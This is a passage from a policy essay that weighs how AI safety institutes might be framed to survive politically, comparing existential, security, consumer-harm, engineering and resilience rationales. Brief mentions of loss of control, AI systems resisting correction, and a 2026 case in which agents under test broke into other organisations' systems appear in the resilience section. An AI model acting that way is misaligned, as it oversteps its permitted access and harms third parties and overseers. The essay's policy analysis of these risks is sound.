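Opposition to existential framing is easy to confuse with opposition to AI regulation because many people hold both views, but some hold only one. In 2024 Lofgren wanted regulation but thought the emphasis on existential risk was a mistake, and many scholars who write about hype take the same position. Vance takes the possibility of losing control of AI seriously enough to have read about it, but he still opposes strict rules.

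Objections to the frame are most visible among people who were not being regulated at the time, such as the NIST staff. The business lobby has objected too. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech as a move away from "addressing AI as inherently a safety issue". But the Chamber also dislikes regulation, so it may be objecting mostly to the regulation the frame leads to.

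Objections to regulation are more consistent. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, Sacks said in March 2026 that he had quarrelled with Anthropic because it wanted a "permissioning regime" for chips and models, which he thought too heavy-handed. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation when he renamed the institute in 2025. Leading the Future spent its money opposing a state law. Trump has accepted voluntary testing, outside auditors and company safety teams, but he has rejected strong mandatory rules both when calling the danger a hoax and when promising to manage it carefully.

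This suggests that in Washington dislike of regulation came first, and that talk of extinction mainly gave opponents an insult and someone to blame. An institution with legal powers will make enemies however modestly its founders describe the danger. In Paris, Vance also criticised the European Union's laws on data protection and online platforms, which have nothing to do with extinction.

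## Would a different framing last longer?

If an institution's legal powers create opponents no matter how modestly its founders speak, changing the framing won't remove the opposition. A new framing might still bring the institution more money, or more people who would object to its closure. Campaigners and scholars have proposed several replacements for existential framing, each meant to attract different defenders. No one has compared them directly, so the case for each depends on who would benefit from the institution under that framing and what work its staff would give up.

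### National security

IFP makes the best case for a security rationale, which it calls "readiness". The American government had more than a year's warning that AI would soon be able to carry out large cyberattacks. Yet weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos in spring 2026, the agency that defends the country's infrastructure still had no access to it. IFP presents the testing centre as protection against the next surprise, and points out that the $84 million it wants for the centre would buy one F-35A fighter. That is also more than a tenth of what the administration proposed to spend on all of NIST's laboratories in 2027, so the centre will look cheaper to a legislator who thinks of it as defence than to one who thinks of it as science.

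Both American parties vote for defence spending, so this rationale should also survive elections better than one associated with a single movement. Its drawbacks are easier to document. After Britain's institute dropped its work on bias, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that it no longer saw discrimination as a priority. Secrecy is another drawback and is harder to avoid, because published results of hacking tests can tell an attacker which model to use. But the public has little reason to miss an institute that publishes nothing, which is what American officials wanted from their centre in June 2026.

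Talk of security can also become an argument against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to beat its rivals. People who hold this belief assume that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that speed adds more to national security than oversight does. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. As evidence that a lead won't last, Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A minister might still see a narrow gap as a reason to hurry. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems and thinks they call for stronger rules, but Sears's history of the great powers suggests that frightened rivals seldom reason this way.

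A security rationale may also protect the testing but not the office that does it, as happened in Washington when the National Security Agency took on much of the work.

### Jobs, children and fraud

Trippenbach and colleagues would start from harms that voters already recognise. In their message test, jobs came first and extinction last. They also draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 per cent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. The researchers hope that campaigns on these subjects will make AI matter more to voters until politicians feel a demand for rules, which could then cover the rarer dangers too.

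This would give an institution voters in every state who cared about its work, which the American arms control agency lacked. The message test did not include fraud, but fraud has a further advantage. It happens every week, so a body that fights it can report cases solved and money recovered.

The plan is weakest in the step from harm to remedy. A father who worries about his daughter's chatbot may want age limits or the right to sue, which a consumer regulator and a court can provide. Neither remedy requires a laboratory that tests whether a model can copy itself to another computer, so voters might get what they asked for without any increase in the testing budget.

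Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an exception to their theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed opinion and policy even though nobody had lived through the catastrophe it showed. They explain that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered bombed cities. They credit similar memories with producing the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was founded in 1957 and still inspects nuclear sites. So fear of catastrophe can help to found a lasting institution when people have some experience to connect it to. The AI break-ins of 2026 supplied a little of that experience, but far less than Hiroshima did.

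### Standards and innovation

Some advocates of AI would drop the emphasis on danger. On the day Britain's institute changed its name, Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a pro-innovation research group, argued that ministers should have gone further and created an "AI Solutions Institute". According to ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), this institute would have been a global hub for best practice in using AI.

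Industry might well defend such a body, because clear rules can help companies sell products. Few American firms knew what they could legally do with small drones until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016, after which registrations rose rapidly. Companies that had built their products around an institute's standards would have a stake in keeping it open, and Patashnik thinks reforms need this kind of support.

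The institute could come to depend on the companies it should be criticising. The US Atomic Energy Commission is a precedent. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics complained that its enthusiasm for reactors made it lenient. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One case proves little, but industry's goodwill did not save the Atomic Energy Commission, and the separate safety regulator has lasted longer.

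### Safety as ordinary engineering

An institute could instead present its work as a continuation of what engineers already do for aircraft and medicines, which people can support without believing in superintelligence. *AI Safety for Everyone*, which Kasirzadeh co-wrote, supports this framing with a review of 383 papers, selected from nearly 2,800. Many dealt with keeping automated systems within set limits, coping with bad data or resisting deliberate attack, which are familiar problems in control theory, reliability engineering and cyber security. The review warns that existential framing misleads the public about what safety researchers do, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential risk.

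But the review also gives a reason not to rely on this approach alone. Of its eight types of risk, noisy or unusual data was the most common in the literature, and undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system would let people correct it, was the least common. An institute that took its priorities from these papers would spend least on some of the problems closest to loss of control, although monitoring, the second most common type, also matters for loss of control. The imbalance is partly due to the review's method. The search terms included "robust", which brings in many papers on noisy data. The search also ended in November 2023 and mostly excluded unreviewed papers and online forums, where much of the work on loss of control appears.

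*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) raises the related objection that defining AI safety as a kind of safety engineering excludes some work that would reduce harm from AI. Research on treaties or legal liability would be a likely example. An institute with an engineering mandate might be very secure politically but have no authority to ask whether a company should build a system at all.

### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend that governments concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. They argue that experts will not agree on whether AI leads to uncontrollable superintelligence, so governments should prefer policies that help either way, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise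 in government. A testing institute fits that list, so people on both sides of the superintelligence debate could support it.

The idea has since spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and announce a new research organisation to work on it, among other subjects. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, apply the approach to American critical infrastructure, where they think companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. British ministers used similar reasoning to justify extra funding for their institute in October 2026.

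Advocates of resilience admit that it is hard to sell. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate, all of which the American government does badly. Restrictions on AI companies look simpler because a president can impose them alone. They also place the burden on the firms that create the risk, which many people find satisfying.

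Under a resilience framing, money would go to hospitals, power companies, water suppliers and firms that make synthetic DNA, and a central institute would be one recipient among dozens. A hostile government could not end the programme by closing one office, and hospitals that received help would have reason to defend it. But the institute might be easy to cut, since the programme would continue without it.

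Resilience is also less neutral than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful models widely available and having several competing regulators, and they accept that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control. They consider catastrophic misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals disastrously different from its makers') the most speculative risk they discuss, because nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to hurry would be switched off and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

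The 2026 incidents only partly support this argument. The agents misbehaved during testing, before release, as the argument implies. But they entered other organisations' systems during those tests, so the testing itself did harm.

The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay on normal technology, then asked what would follow if it was wrong. He has argued that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary limits on what companies may sell. The Substack writer oliviahelens writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. If so, a body mandated only to build resilience would be preparing for too small a danger.

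### The case for naming extinction

People who want to keep the existential frame can argue that if AI could end humanity, some public body should have the job of saying so, and that a body founded to fight fraud may have neither the authority nor the staff to do it.

They can also argue that euphemism damages judgement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the term "discourse impairment" for cases where people and institutions fail to deal with an existential risk because they find it hard to talk about. It cites work suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and that concern for reputation can affect which problems scientists study. Similarly, researchers at an AI institute who learned that ministers disliked the phrase "loss of control" might first leave it out of their summaries and later stop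 proposing projects on it. They would then be telling the government less about a danger it had hired them to monitor.

Euphemism could also reduce public trust. Opponents already accuse safety advocates of concealing their motives and donors. If officials privately feared extinction while telling voters that their institute existed to stop scams, a leaked email revealing this would support the accusation about motives.

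Some evidence suggests that blunt warnings persuade people who hear them out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 56 per cent of readers became moderately or much more supportive of federal AI regulation after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence.

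The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, and people who have just read a persuasive article often repeat its argument to the researcher. Neither result shows how people who would rather not listen respond, which is what worries Trippenbach and colleagues.

Complete candour could also make a testing institute look pointless. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*, says that artificial superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" and wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI development. People who accept that view will want much stronger action than testing by a few dozen evaluators.

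Narayanan and Kapoor make a more principled objection, that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious argument against banning AI models based on extinction forecasts, but it applies much less to paying scientists to find out whether the forecasts are plausible.

### Forty people and two mandates

A hypothetical institute shows how much a mandate can matter. Suppose it has 40 technical staff, who can work on loss of control or on AI-enabled fraud. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, they cost $14 million a year, close to the American centre's 2026 budget. Suppose also that staff do the most useful projects first, so each team's results grow with the square root of its size. A team must then quadruple to double its results.

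The director puts L people on loss of control and F on fraud, and tries to make this total as large as possible:

a√L + b√F, where L + F = 40

Here a and b are the weights the mandate gives each subject. The best division of staff is L/F = (a/b)², so a subject with twice the weight of the other gets four times the staff.

| Mandate | Staff on loss of control | Staff on fraud | Results on loss of control (√L) | Results on fraud (√F) |
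|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent catastrophe; loss of control counts double | 32 | 8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Fight crime; fraud counts double | 8 | 32 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Fight crime; loss of control not mentioned | 0 | 40 | 0 | 6.3 |
| Fight crime; 16 posts reserved for loss of control | 16 | 24 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

Moving from the catastrophe mandate to the crime mandate halves the yearly results on loss of control, so the institute would have to last twice as long to achieve as much. If the chance of closing is constant from year to year, the crime mandate would have to halve it, say from 10 to 5 per cent. Lewis found a gap of about that size between American agencies that Congress had created by law and those it had not. A crime mandate would therefore have to protect the institute about as well as a statute does, and nobody has shown that any framing has an effect that large.

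Reserving 16 posts lowers results on fraud by 13 per cent and raises results on loss of control by 41 per cent, compared with the ordinary crime mandate. The institute then needs to last only 1.4 times as long as the catastrophe body to match it. If the mandate leaves out loss of control entirely, the institute cannot match the catastrophe body however long it lasts.

Real institutes are less clear-cut. A team that learns to monitor AI agents may help with both problems, and directors have some freedom, as the American centre's guidance on incidents during testing shows. An institute that survives by fighting fraud also keeps trained people whom a later government could move to other work. But research on loss of control may be most valuable before companies build the systems it concerns, in which case an institute's long life would do little to make up for a late start.

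### Combining frames

Most governments already give more than one reason for their AI safety institutions. In a short letter explaining the British institute's new name, Kyle (2025) gave several, including economic opportunity, and added that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations".

Nuclear history suggests which missions an agency can successfully combine. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and power, and checks that they do not divert it to weapons, so even a poor country with little fear of the bomb has a reason to belong. The American Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion with control, but it judged the safety of the same companies whose growth it was meant to encourage. An AI institute could probably address several dangers, or offer free testing tools, more safely than it could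 promote its country's AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise between the two views of AI will work, because a policy meant to contain a superintelligence may worsen ordinary risks by concentrating power. Their objection is a good one when it comes to releasing powerful open models, where a government has to choose. It applies less to an institute that tests models and publishes the results, since they think transparency is useful on any view of AI's future.

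The evidence modestly supports combining the rare danger of losing control of AI with other concerns, provided the mandate names that danger. The British institute's mixture of concerns brought money, and research on loss of control continued. The EU's law covers both discrimination and loss of control, and its rules on the largest models survived the Digital Omnibus. The American centre also has several purposes, but its staff have had to take up loss of control without a mandate for it. Ministers also have to mention the danger in public, which Kyle's first press release failed to do. These are only three cases, with different laws and ruling parties.
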